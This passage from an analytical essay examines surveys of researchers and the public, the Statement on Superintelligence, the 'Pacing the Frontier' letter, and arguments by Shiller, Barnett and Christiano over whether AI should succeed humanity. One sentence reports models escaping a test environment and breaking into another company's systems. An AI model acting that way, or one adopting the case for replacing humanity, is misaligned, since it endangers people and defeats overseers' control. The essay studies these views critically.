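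Answers to a poll question about *conscious* successors would also be hard to interpret. In the 2023 AIMS survey, one in five US adults believed that some AI systems were already sentient. If a poll asked these people about handing the world to conscious AI, they might picture an existing chatbot, while others might picture a mind far beyond any human's.

A good first survey would ask a random sample of people, instead of visitors to Tegmark's website, whether they would accept each of the twelve futures on his list, not which one they like best. Half could read Conn's description of Descendants, with its image of proud parents, and the other half a plain account of humanity dying out while AIs carry on. If far more people accepted the first version, they may have been responding to the image of proud parents rather than to the AIs.

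## Where researchers and the public agree and differ

AI researchers expect far more good from AI than the public does. But the two groups worry about many of the same harms, and neither has much faith in the companies that build AI or the governments that regulate it. Three research teams have found parts of this pattern by comparing both groups' answers to the same questions. None seems to have asked how people would feel about AI replacing humanity. The closest question was whether anyone should build AI with experiences of its own, and researchers were much more willing than the public to allow it.

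### Who took part

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London invited 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers online to take a survey. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 replies, about 4% of those invited. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire. More than three-quarters of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations, so the results mostly describe academics. The team reused questions from 2023 surveys of the UK public, including one by the Office for National Statistics. The respondents worked in 92 countries, but the team checked that those in the UK didn't answer very differently.

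Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers a survey of 5,410 US adults, recruited through randomly chosen home addresses, and 1,013 AI experts living in the United States. Pew recruited the experts from authors and presenters at 21 conferences, some of which covered policy and ethics. Nobody has a full list of AI experts to weight the answers against, so the expert figures describe only those who replied.

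For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. Only 6.2% of the invited researchers took part. But the team's emails told them only that the topic was related to AI and offered about $50, so researchers with strong feelings about machine consciousness had no special reason to reply.

All three teams collected their answers in 2024. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) points out that the UCL survey was done before reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Opinions may have changed a good deal since then.

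### Benefits and harms

| | Researchers or experts | Public | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks | 87% | 57% | O'Donovan and colleagues |
| AI couldn't have a positive impact on people's lives | Under 1% | 36% | O'Donovan and colleagues |
| AI will be good for the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% | Pew Research Center |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% | Pew Research Center |
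| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% | Pew Research Center |
| Highly concerned about bias in AI's decisions | 55% | 55% | Pew Research Center |
| Want more control over how AI is used in my life | 57% | 55% | Pew Research Center |

Researchers and the public disagree much more about the benefits of AI than about the harms. In the UCL comparison, researchers and the British public most often chose the same three harms from a list: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was people spending less time with each other.

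O'Donovan and colleagues describe another survey, by Luye Bao and two co-authors, that is consistent with these findings. It grouped 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public by how they saw AI's risks and benefits. About 41% of the scientists thought both were high, compared with 21% of the public.

Experts may be more hopeful because they know more about AI or because they have more to gain from it. A machine-learning engineer who expects AI to make her richer and a cashier who expects to lose his job could both be right. In Pew Research Center's survey, 64% of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of experts.

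However, experts were more pessimistic than the public about some jobs. For example, 62% of experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver who told the Associated Press that he feared losing his job, was closer to the experts' view than to the public's.

The larger share of men among the experts explains only part of the gap in optimism. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women thought AI would be good for the United States. The overall figure of 56% implies that about three-quarters of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50%, still nearly three times the public's 17%. Female experts were also more optimistic than men in the general public, of whom 22% expected a good result.

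Some apparent disagreements come from people who have no opinion. In the UCL survey, 47% of academic researchers said that companies should need a creator's explicit permission to train AI on their work. Only 37% of the British public agreed, but 25% of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of researchers. If we leave those people out, the two figures are almost identical:

$$\frac{47}{95} \approx 49\%, \qquad \frac{37}{75} \approx 49\%.$$

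### The 3% who worry most about existential risk

The UCL team asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer, 3.4% named existential risk, which is about 126 people. More of them named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) or the impact on jobs (7.1%). Ananya Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, presents the result as a corrective to media hype in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

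Researchers who don't name extinction as their greatest worry about AI may still think it is possible and important. The median answer in AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers was a 5% chance that AI causes extinction. A researcher who gave that answer might name misinformation as their greatest worry because it is already happening.

The figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers. The team counted alignment and control (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately. The last category included one researcher's fear of the "eventual disempowerment of humans". Adding these three categories to the figure gives 10.4% of respondents, about as many as worried about malicious use. The true share is probably lower, because the team could put an answer in up to three categories. Karanam acknowledges that more researchers wrote about control than about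 existential risk.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology rather than a potential superintelligence. But 51% of their respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, while 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. The team didn't define AGI or ask when it would arrive, so some respondents may have pictured a slightly better chatbot, and others a machine that can do everything people can, which would be hard to call a normal technology.

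Respondents who believed that AGI is inevitable were more likely than those who didn't to want companies to develop AI as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% compared with 1%).

According to Tech Brew, 29% of all the researchers the UCL team surveyed wanted AI developed as quickly as possible and about 40% didn't. The 29% isn't directly comparable to the 5% of US adults who wanted maximum speed in the Future of Life Institute's poll, because the institute asked about *superhuman* AI and the UCL team asked about AI in general. For example, a researcher could want faster progress on cancer screening but none on superintelligence.

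### Who should decide what gets built

Neither group has much trust in companies or the government to handle AI well. Pew Research Center found that 59% of US adults and 55% of experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Among experts who worked at private companies, the figure was 39%. Most people in both groups also doubted that the government would regulate AI effectively, and most worried more that it would do too little than too much.

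The UCL team reports in *Visions, values, voices* (2025) that researchers tend to attribute the public's distrust to a lack of knowledge, a view called the "deficit model". Pew's figures count against this explanation, because experts know a lot about AI but distrust AI companies nearly as much as the public does.

According to the same report, researchers want the public involved "downstream, not upstream". The public would have a say in how people use AI once it exists, but less of a say in which systems researchers build. This may work for a chatbot, because people can refuse to use it or demand changes. It would be a bad way to decide about a superintelligence that could replace humanity, because it might be too late to refuse by the time anyone consulted the public.

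### Should anyone build conscious AI?

Faggella wants a worthy successor to be conscious, so it matters whether people would allow anyone to build a conscious machine. Dreksler and colleagues asked about AI with "subjective experience", which they defined as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including seeing things and feeling pleasure or pain.

Researchers and the public made similar forecasts. The median researcher gave a 1% chance that such AI already existed, a 25% chance that it would exist by 2034 and a 70% chance by 2100. The public's medians were 5%, 30% and 60%.

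The two groups differed much more over whether to build it:

| Statement about AI with subjective experience | Researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should never choose to build it | 17% agree, 59% disagree | 41% agree, 31% disagree |
| Governments should ban it | 66% disagree | 31% agree, 41% disagree |
| Governments should regulate it now | 41% agree, 40% disagree | 66% agree |
| It would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI | 46% agree, 25% disagree | 59% agree, 14% disagree |

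Each person saw a random half of the full list of statements, so only about 400 members of the public and fewer than 300 researchers responded to each one. The margins of error are therefore about 5 points, far too small to explain the 24-point gap between the public and researchers on whether developers should never build superintelligent AI.

Only 31% of the public in Dreksler and colleagues' survey supported a government ban, which casts doubt on the 69% support for banning sentient AI in the 2023 AIMS survey. Dreksler and colleagues let people answer that they neither agreed nor disagreed, or didn't know, and 28% of the public chose one of these answers. Their definition also mentioned seeing and hearing, and a machine that can see and hear may sound less disturbing than one that can suffer. More people thought developers should never build such AI than thought governments should ban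 it, so some Americans may consider it wrong without wanting to make it illegal.

Researchers are more willing than the public to build conscious AI, but their answers about its rights don't suggest that many are eager to hand over power. Both groups gave the least support to granting it autonomy, civil and political rights such as voting, or "computing rights", which include access to energy and the freedom to develop itself. An AI that led the world would need most of these. Only 35% of researchers supported computing rights, compared with 49% of the public. However, someone might reject rights for an AI that lives alongside people and accept an AI that outlives them.

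The groups also disagreed about what an unconscious machine could do. Most of the public thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write a complex book. There was no task on the team's list that most researchers thought required it. If the researchers are right, companies could build a machine that outperforms people at everything and feels nothing. Competition would then not necessarily produce conscious successors, though Verdon and bayeslord assume it will.

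### The Statement on Superintelligence

Researchers have also signed public statements about advanced AI. One is the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), which the Future of Life Institute published on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that companies can build it "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in".

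The AI researchers who signed include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio. Five Nobel laureates also signed, along with former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reported that more than 1,000 experts and public figures had signed. The total later passed 50,000, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

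The signatories don't agree about what they signed. Russell said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. In Asia Times, another scientist who signed called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". Bengio spoke of what people must do to "safely advance toward superintelligence", while the actor Stephen Fry saw no need to build it at all. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes Russell, Bengio and Fry.

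One objection to the statement is that its scientific condition may be circular. Scientists might need to experiment on something close to superintelligence before they could agree that it was safe, and a strict prohibition could forbid those experiments. A supporter could reply that researchers could learn from weaker systems, just as drug companies learn a lot from animals before they test a drug on people. But a weaker system might behave well only because it isn't powerful enough to do anything else.

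It is also unclear how much agreement would count as a consensus. Researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey disagreed widely about the chance of extinction, and if they remain this divided, a temporary prohibition could become permanent. Sutton would add that an authority able to enforce the prohibition would itself be dangerous.

Other critics, including O'Donovan and colleagues, want policymakers to deal with harms that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. But governments can address both present and future harms, and laws against deepfakes wouldn't make superintelligence safer.

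The statement's demand for public support matters most for the question of replacement. Even if scientists one day agreed on how to build a superintelligence safely, the public could still refuse it. Sutton said that change should be voluntary, and requiring public support is one way to make it so.

Max Tegmark said in the press release that "experts want to ban" superintelligence. Some eminent experts do, but thousands of signatures can't show what most experts want, because nobody knows how many saw the statement and declined to sign. The three surveys described above don't show this either, because their published results don't cover a ban on superintelligence.

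### What the "Pacing the Frontier" signatories asked for

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", warning that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. Because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, the employees asked the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

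The letter's signatories wanted companies to be able to slow down together later, with an outside body checking that everyone did. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter appeared shortly after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

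A first-day copy of the list, posted in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, later gave a total of 1,324. The signatories include Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Dean Ball, who described how humanity might lose its primacy without anyone choosing that outcome.

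In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes estimates that 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind laboratory signed the letter. These shares probably understate support, because they are based on LinkedIn staff numbers that include salespeople and recruiters who may never have seen the letter. They also don't measure what the other 90% or more of employees think.

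### What a signature shows about replacement

People with very different hopes for the future signed "Pacing the Frontier". Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". His colleague Vie McCoy, who doesn't favour stopping, looks forward to people living in a galaxy with "a pantheon of artificial superintelligences". According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks pacing AI could do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers having a plan to panicking.

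Daniel Faggella also supports the letter, which he sees as a middle way between an international tyranny and letting uncontrollable AI loose. Amodei, who called turning over governance to AI a terrible idea, supports it too. So people can back the letter because they never want AI to take over, or because they want to choose the right AI first.

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, complained that the letter is vague about which risks it means. The signatories want time to "address emerging risks", which could mean AI systems that hack other companies, or AI that "might replace humanity as the smartest entities on the planet". Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is ambiguous, but thinks this was deliberate and wise because it let more people sign.

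Signing the letter is some evidence that a person rejects the most extreme form of e/acc, but not that they reject succession. Someone who wanted AI built as fast as possible, whatever happened to humans, would have little reason to ask for a slowdown. McCoy expected his accelerationist followers to be unhappy and promised them that he would oppose any permanent pause.

A signature on the Statement on Superintelligence is slightly stronger evidence, because its signatories want superintelligence to be controllable. Viktor might hesitate to sign it, but Grace, who would tolerate replacement but not choose it, could sign sincerely.

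Nearly a quarter of the people listed as signatories to "Pacing the Frontier" on its first day, 267 out of 1,134, signed anonymously. The request was mild, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Some may just have wanted to avoid attention from strangers. But if so many employees hide their names when they agree with their employer, few would put their names to the view that human extinction is acceptable. So a lack of signed statements supporting that view would be poor evidence that nobody holds it.

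### Do successionists make people distrust AI?

A campaigner could use a quotation such as Sutton's "we should not resist succession" to great effect. Politicians and campaigners say that AI companies want to replace people, but it's harder to show that they got the idea from successionists.

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, made the clearest political attack on transhumanism, a philosophy related to successionism. In September 2025 he told a conservative conference that its goal "means replacing common people", according to *Hawley Decries Transhumanism as Elitists' Contempt for Common People* (Adams, 2025). Transhumanists want to enhance humans, not end humanity, so this was not an attack on successionism, although it sounds like one. Hawley was also talking about class and work. In *ICYMI* (2025), his office headlined the speech with the claim that AI "threatens the working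 man".

In 2026 Hawley continued to campaign on AI. His office describes *Hawley Op-Ed* (Hawley, 2026) as an article about jobs, data centres and safety. A voter could share all three concerns without having heard of successionists.

Bernie Sanders, on the left, has proposed banning superintelligence, saying that humanity's future "cannot be left in the hands of a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). He is objecting to who decides, and his objection would apply even if all of those oligarchs loved humanity. Steve Bannon told Blaze Media that AI is the most important thing happening in the history of our species, a view that someone who welcomed AI replacing humanity could share.

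Campaigners for the Statement on Superintelligence come closer to accusing companies of successionism. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, said that AI corporations are racing towards AI "that is designed to replace people". Prince Harry said that AI should "serve humanity, not replace it". As Hardin quotes them, neither man specifies whether "replace" means taking people's jobs or taking their place on Earth, and neither cites anyone who wants the latter.

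The religious leaders in the press release object mainly to the danger. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called creating superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral", and Walter Kim, another evangelical, warned against machines "we cannot control". Christians who believe that God gave humans a special place in creation might have a further reason to object to a successor, but neither man makes that argument there.

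Journalists have made the connection most directly. Vox ran Samuel's report under a call for "a new humanism" before the successionists win. Former congressman Brad Carson knew about the view, since he spoke at Faggella's meeting in New York to argue against it. Reports about insiders have also influenced what executives say. Amodei was responding to one when he rejected handing over governance.

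This evidence shows influence on a few people who follow the subject closely. That successionists have made the wider public distrust AI has been asserted but not shown, and the timing suggests they are not the main cause. Pew Research Center found in August 2024 that 51% of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI and that most had little confidence in AI companies. Samuel's report and the argument over handoverism came about two years later. Sutton and Page had made their remarks by August 2024, but few of the people Pew surveyed are likely to have heard them.

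Researchers could test whether such remarks increase distrust now. They could show a random half of a sample a real quotation from a successionist, show the other half a neutral remark about AI, and ask everyone how much they trust AI companies. If about 40% of people trusted the companies and each group had 1,000 people, the margin of error on the difference would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.4 \times 0.6}{1000}} \approx 4 \text{ percentage points}.$$

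The effect might be too small for this survey to detect. When YouGov tested arguments about a six-month pause in 2023, support changed by no more than 4 points. A quotation in which someone accepts human extinction could change opinions more than a list of worried technology leaders, but the views of people who already distrust AI companies can't shift much further.

### Do a few loud voices distort the picture?

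The UCL team writes, in a passage that Tech Brew quotes, that researchers' varied views are "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people". They were referring to company leaders, AI evangelists and self-proclaimed experts, not successionists in particular. But their complaint applies at least as well to successionists, who are more extreme and may be much rarer. O'Donovan and colleagues also suggest that the debate may be alienating the public and discouraging people from taking part in decisions about AI.

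They have a good case about researchers in general. Besides their own results, they cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 77% prioritized designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over directly pursuing AGI. A reader who knew only about Sutton, Verdon and the meetings in New York and San Francisco would badly misjudge what most AI researchers care about.

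But most AI researchers will not decide whether to build superintelligence, so their views matter less than those of the people who will. If Lanier is right that the few successionists hold influential positions, their views deserve attention. Reporters can avoid misleading people by making clear who said something and what power that person has, instead of writing that "AI researchers" want to replace humanity.

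The UCL survey can't show how common such views are among the people with that power, because most of its respondents work at universities. O'Donovan and colleagues warn that as AI research moves into companies, which have reasons to be secretive, it could become harder to learn what researchers think.

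## The philosophical argument over artificial replacement

Page, Sutton and Faggella gave their reasons for accepting AI successors mostly in conversations and talks, where it is easy to skip a step. The philosopher Derek Shiller wrote out the argument in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, a 2017 paper in the journal *Bioethics*. He concludes that humanity should one day engineer its own extinction so that artificial creatures can use the Earth's resources to live better lives than ours.

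### Shiller's argument

Shiller's reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural minds in every morally relevant way they choose, including consciousness.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out the faults that make human lives worse, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody could satisfy.
3. If people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who comes to exist.
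4. Land, energy and raw materials are limited, and artificial creatures could turn them into more well-being than humans can.
5. Humanity could die out in comfort, so the cost to people would be low.
6. Therefore, once people can design such creatures, they should bring the human race to an end and devote its resources to them.

Shiller assumes the claims about technology and argues only briefly that artificial minds could be conscious. He reasons that engineers can already imitate some of what neurons do, so a machine made of artificial neurons in the right arrangement should behave like a person, and it would then be hard to deny that it has feelings like a person's. The argument is stronger for a machine that copies the brain than for one that works differently.

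He spends more effort on the duty to future generations, which he calls the Future Beneficence Principle. Suppose a country burns all its oil, leaving the people born there in 2200 poor. If it had saved the oil, different couples would have met and had different children, so those particular people would never have lived. They therefore can't say the country made them worse off. Nearly everyone still thinks it did something wrong, so we must have reasons to care how well future people live, whoever they turn out to be.

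Shiller argues that these reasons also apply to benefits. If it is wrong to make the future much worse for a small gain, it is hard to explain why making it much better for a small sacrifice wouldn't be good. Most large policies also do both good and harm in the far future, so if only the harm counted, people could hardly do anything.

Shiller then borrows the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle that parents choosing between possible children should pick the one they expect to have the best life. Shiller says parents should therefore choose an artificial child over a human one if the artificial child would have a better life, and that it doesn't matter that the child is made of silicon.

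### What kind of extinction he has in mind

Shiller rules out force and suicide. He imagines each generation of humans being much smaller than the one before, or people having artificial children instead of human ones. He says the last humans would have their artificial offspring for company. He claims that replacing ourselves is "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species", but he doesn't say that people would do wrong by refusing, and he accepts that they may have a right to human children.

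Extinction would be very difficult to bring about in this way. Suppose 99% of people took Shiller's advice and 1%, about 80 million, did not. If couples in the minority had four children each, their numbers would double every generation and exceed 10 billion after seven generations. Humanity would die out only if practically everyone agreed, or if somebody stopped the rest from having children, which Shiller doesn't propose.

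His reasoning also supports conclusions that many readers will be reluctant to accept. In a footnote, he gives about equal plausibility to the thesis that people should eradicate all animal life on Earth, because wild animals suffer a great deal and artificial creatures could make better use of the resources. If engineers later designed a happier model, the same argument would imply that the existing artificial creatures should make way for it. Shiller could reply that the replacements would stop once lives were as good as they could be, but nobody could be sure that a better design was impossible.

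### Reasons to keep humans

Shiller answers three objections in the article. The first is that imperfection makes human lives deeper, since an achievement means less if nobody could have failed. He agrees that lives may need obstacles, but doubts that humans have exactly the right number of them. He notes that parents don't teach their children to be bad with money so that financial stability will mean more. If some imperfections are good, designers could include those in artificial beings and leave out harmful ones such as cancer.

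Another objection is that people could use medicine and genetics to perfect themselves. Shiller thinks it would be easier to start again, because nobody designed human bodies to be easy to repair and genes interact in complicated ways. Even perfected humans would need farmland and a lot of space.

He also considers whether humans add to the world's diversity, as gorillas and blue whales do. He replies that artificial creatures could differ from one another far more than people do, and that humans have been terrible for the diversity of nature. He adds that a token number of humans could stay on in small communities.

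That concession weakens Shiller's case for extinction. If humans kept 1% of the resources, the artificial population would only need to be about 1% smaller. Creatures that need no food or air could also live in places where people can't. Shiller writes about the resources of one planet, and if his creatures could leave it, there would be much less reason for humans to die out.

Shiller invites sceptics to say what is valuable about humans that nobody could replace, and he dismisses naturalness as an arbitrary choice. The philosopher G. A. Cohen offered a different answer to questions like this. He thought that when something valuable exists, we have a reason to keep that thing, not merely the amount of value it contains. If someone offered to demolish Venice and build a slightly more beautiful city, most people would refuse, even if they believed the promise. But this reason can be outweighed,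 and the improvement Shiller proposes is enormous.

### The replies in print

Few philosophers seem to have answered Shiller directly. PhilArchive's *Citations of* page for his article lists one paper, published by Elizabeth Finneron-Burns in 2024. She argues that "humanity" is harder to define than it seems, and that people's reasons for preventing extinction often depend on what they mean by it. Shiller's plan would end humanity if the word refers to a biological species, but his artificial creatures might count as part of humanity if it refers to beings who reason, love and make art.

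A short blog post, Crealectics' *The Naivety of Transhumanists* (2019), replies that humans have been making themselves artificial for thousands of years. Language and writing are artificial, since children have to learn them, and they have improved people's lives. This is true, but a girl who learns to write is still her parents' daughter. Language and writing changed people a great deal without replacing them, whereas Shiller wants to replace them.

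Philosophers had a fuller debate in 2024 over a milder proposal by Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça, who imagine a future in which Earth becomes uninhabitable for humans and all other carbon-based life. They suggest that people could create silicon-based successors before that happens. In *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) explain that they would instruct an AI so that it had typical human dispositions and as much human knowledge as possible, rather than upload anyone's mind.

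In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Erler worries that Lavazza and Vilaça's plan for AI successors could make people too quick to accept extinction instead of trying to prevent it. He also asks how much such a future would be worth if the successors weren't conscious. In *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* (2024), Lavazza and Vilaça reply that they also welcome efforts to prevent extinction, because human life is full of value. They see the successors as more like heirs in a will, which people can write without agreeing to die.

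In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that our lives have more meaning if lives like ours continue after we die, and that artificial offspring could provide this. That would make Shiller's last generation less miserable. But people who created artificial offspring could also have human children.

### Barnett on the case for delay

Matthew Barnett, a critic of proposals to pause AI, accuses people who want to slow it down of speciesism. Many effective altruists argue that a catastrophe that ended civilisation would destroy almost all the value of the future, while delaying AI would postpone that value only slightly. On this view, even a small reduction in the risk would justify a long delay.

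Barnett thinks this is a good argument for stopping an asteroid, which would leave nobody to build a civilisation. But if AIs killed or overpowered humanity, they might go on to fill the galaxy with thinking beings. A utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible and doesn't mind whose it is, would need a further reason to think this future worse than a human one. Barnett says people seldom give one, and he suspects they simply prefer the human species.

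He calls human extinction a disaster for everyone alive at the time, and he accepts that a utilitarian could consistently support delay by arguing that AIs would be unconscious or would suffer. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he suggests that people underrate AI futures because they picture a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips.

Critics replied that people share genes and culture with the next human generation, and so probably share many of its values. The critics expected people to have much less in common with an AI. Barnett answered that companies train AIs on human data, so AIs won't have random values. He also suggested rereading such arguments with "North American values" in place of "human values", to see whether they still sound impartial. He thinks the AI future could be much better or much worse than ours, and that because we don't know which, we should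 suspend judgement.

Barnett is right that the usual argument for delay needs another premise, but he is less convincing when he compares AI takeover to the ordinary replacement of one generation by the next. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives. The key difference from extinction seems to be that others will outlive them. Barnett could reply that AIs would outlive them too, but a dying woman may take comfort in the thought that her grandchildren will outlive her and none in the thought that AIs will, and utilitarianism doesn't determine which survivors she should care about.

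Barnett also uses a thought experiment about what people value. In one scenario, everyone alives gets another hundred years in a utopia, then dies painlessly, and conscious aliens settle the Earth. In the other, everyone alive suffers two hellish years and a painful death, and then a completely new set of humans replaces them. He expects most people to prefer the utopia, even though humanity goes extinct in it.

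They probably would, but the scenarios differ by a century of happiness as well as by who comes next. It would be fairer to give everybody the utopia and then ask whether humans or aliens should follow. Someone who chose humans would care about humanity's survival, even if they cared more about avoiding two years of torture.

### Christiano's good successors

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked in 2018 when an unaligned AI would be morally valuable. He calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants, so an unaligned AI could still have admirable aims of its own. He guessed that "which AIs are good successors?" was the most important question in moral philosophy at the time. He reasoned that most moral questions can wait until people have safe AI to help with them, but this one can't, because people might hand over the world to AI before they know the answer.

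Christiano describes an admittedly implausible way to make a good successor, to show that one is possible. Programmers simulate the Earth and let evolution run until it produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours. They then show the simulated people the real world and hand it over to them. These people would run on computers, so they could think far faster than we do and would be safe from most ecological disasters. They would also have a history like ours, so it's at least plausible that they would love their children and dislike pain.

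The programmers could first test whether the simulated aliens were kind. One test would be whether the aliens, in our position, would hand control to another civilisation if the alternative was a serious risk of extinction. This applies the golden rule, which Christiano finds very compelling, to whole civilisations. But critics pointed out that it would be very hard to predict what the aliens would do with real power, and that they might work out that somebody was watching.

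Christiano also argued that what an AI wants matters far more than what it experiences, because its wants determine what happens to everything else. A machine could be blissful while it turned a galaxy into paperclips. Faggella asks whether a successor would carry on consciousness, but we also have to ask what it would do with its power.

One reader objected that if we would be pleased with what the AI did, then its values must match ours in the ways that matter, and so it is aligned. This is mostly a dispute about the word "aligned", but it usefully raises the question of whose values we should judge the AI by. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, a 2023 essay on Christiano's question, considers whether such an AI could be valuable by its own standards and even by ours. Almost any AI with goals might approve of itself, so people deciding whether to create it have to use their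 own values, which can include concern for all beings that can feel.

### An illustrative calculation

Barnett and Shiller both rely on the idea that an AI civilisation might contain far more value than a human one. The following example uses made-up numbers only to show how such an argument works.

Suppose a human civilisation would be worth 1 unit. An AI civilisation would be worth 100 units if its members were conscious and had good lives, and nothing otherwise. If $p$ is the probability that they would be conscious and have good lives, replacement has the higher expected value when

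$$100p > 1, \quad \text{so} \quad p > 1\%.$$

Someone who was 90% sure that AIs would be worthless should then still replace humanity, since a 10% chance of 100 is worth 10. But this conclusion depends mostly on the number 100, which nobody knows how to estimate. If an enthusiast changes it to a million, the calculation favors replacement even when the chance that AIs have any worth is one in a million. Many people will take this as a reason to distrust the method when it multiplies a huge guessed value by a tiny guessed probability.

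The calculation also assumes that people must choose between humans and AIs. If both could flourish, that future would be worth $1 + 100p$, which is always more than replacement would be worth.

The result changes again if AI lives could be bad. Let $b$ be the probability that they would be as bad as the good lives would be good. Replacement then beats a human future only when

$$100p - 100b > 1, \quad \text{so} \quad p > b + 1\%.$$

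If an AI successor is as likely to have bad lives as good ones, say 10% each, the expected value of replacement is zero and humanity should stay. Pain is common among animals, probably because it guides behaviour well, and an AI that didn't care about suffering might build millions of worker machines that felt pain for the same reason. Even an unconscious AI could have negative value, because, as one reader of Christiano's post noted, it might spread through space and displace valuable alien life.

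Waiting could also be very valuable. Suppose researchers could eventually find out for certain what AI lives would be like. If those lives would be good, people could choose replacement, worth 100 units. If not, they could keep the human future, worth 1 unit. With a 10% chance that AI lives would be good, waiting has an expected value of $0.1 \times 100 + 0.9 \times 1 = 10.9$.

| Chances for AI lives | Replace now | Keep humans | Wait and find out |
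|---|---|---|---|
| 10% good, 90% worthless | 10 | 1 | 10.9 |
| 10% good, 10% bad, 80% worthless | 0 | 1 | 10.9 |

If AI lives would at worst have no value, waiting to find out hardly helps, and a 9% risk of civilisation collapsing in the meantime would make it a mistake. If AI lives might be bad, waiting is nearly eleven times better than the best alternative. It would be worth it even if civilisation had only a one in ten chance of lasting long enough to find out.

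Finally, some people think it is wrong to kill innocent people whatever the gain. For them, none of these numbers can justify a violent replacement, just as a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five with his organs. This rule doesn't forbid Shiller's version of replacement, which involves no killing. It also doesn't forbid an AI company from taking a small chance with everyone's lives, unless it covers risking death as well as killing. But extending the rule to every risk of death would also forbid driving.

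### How sure should people be?

People can usually reverse a decision to wait but couldn't reverse extinction, which is a good reason to want more certainty before replacing humanity than before delaying the replacement. This also counts against Barnett's advice to suspend judgement, because if we don't know whether an AI civilisation would be better, we should avoid the choice we can't undo.

Shiller might answer that the kind of extinction he defends would take generations, so people could change their minds. They could at first, but as humans became fewer, the artificial creatures would control more of the world, and the last few thousand people might not be able to reclaim any of it.

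Barnett answers that delaying AI would cause deaths. In a discussion of his essay, he supposed that a ten-year pause would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 1%. He estimated that about 68 million people a year, or 680 million in total, would die during the pause, and that AI could have saved them. That is about 8.3% of humanity, a much greater loss than a 1% chance of everyone dying.

But his figure assumes that AI would otherwise prevent every death from the first year of the decade. A 1% chance of killing 8.2 billion people amounts to 82 million expected deaths, so on Barnett's other assumptions, the pause would save lives unless AI could prevent more than about 12% of all deaths during the decade. If the pause cut the risk from 10% to 5%, it would prevent 410 million expected deaths, and AI would have to prevent about 60% of deaths to offset that. Barnett also counts only people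 who are alive today, while most people who want a pause care about later generations too.

His argument supports medical AI much better than it supports accepting replacement. A cancer patient needs treatment and would presumably prefer to get it with humans still in charge.

### Alexander's conditions

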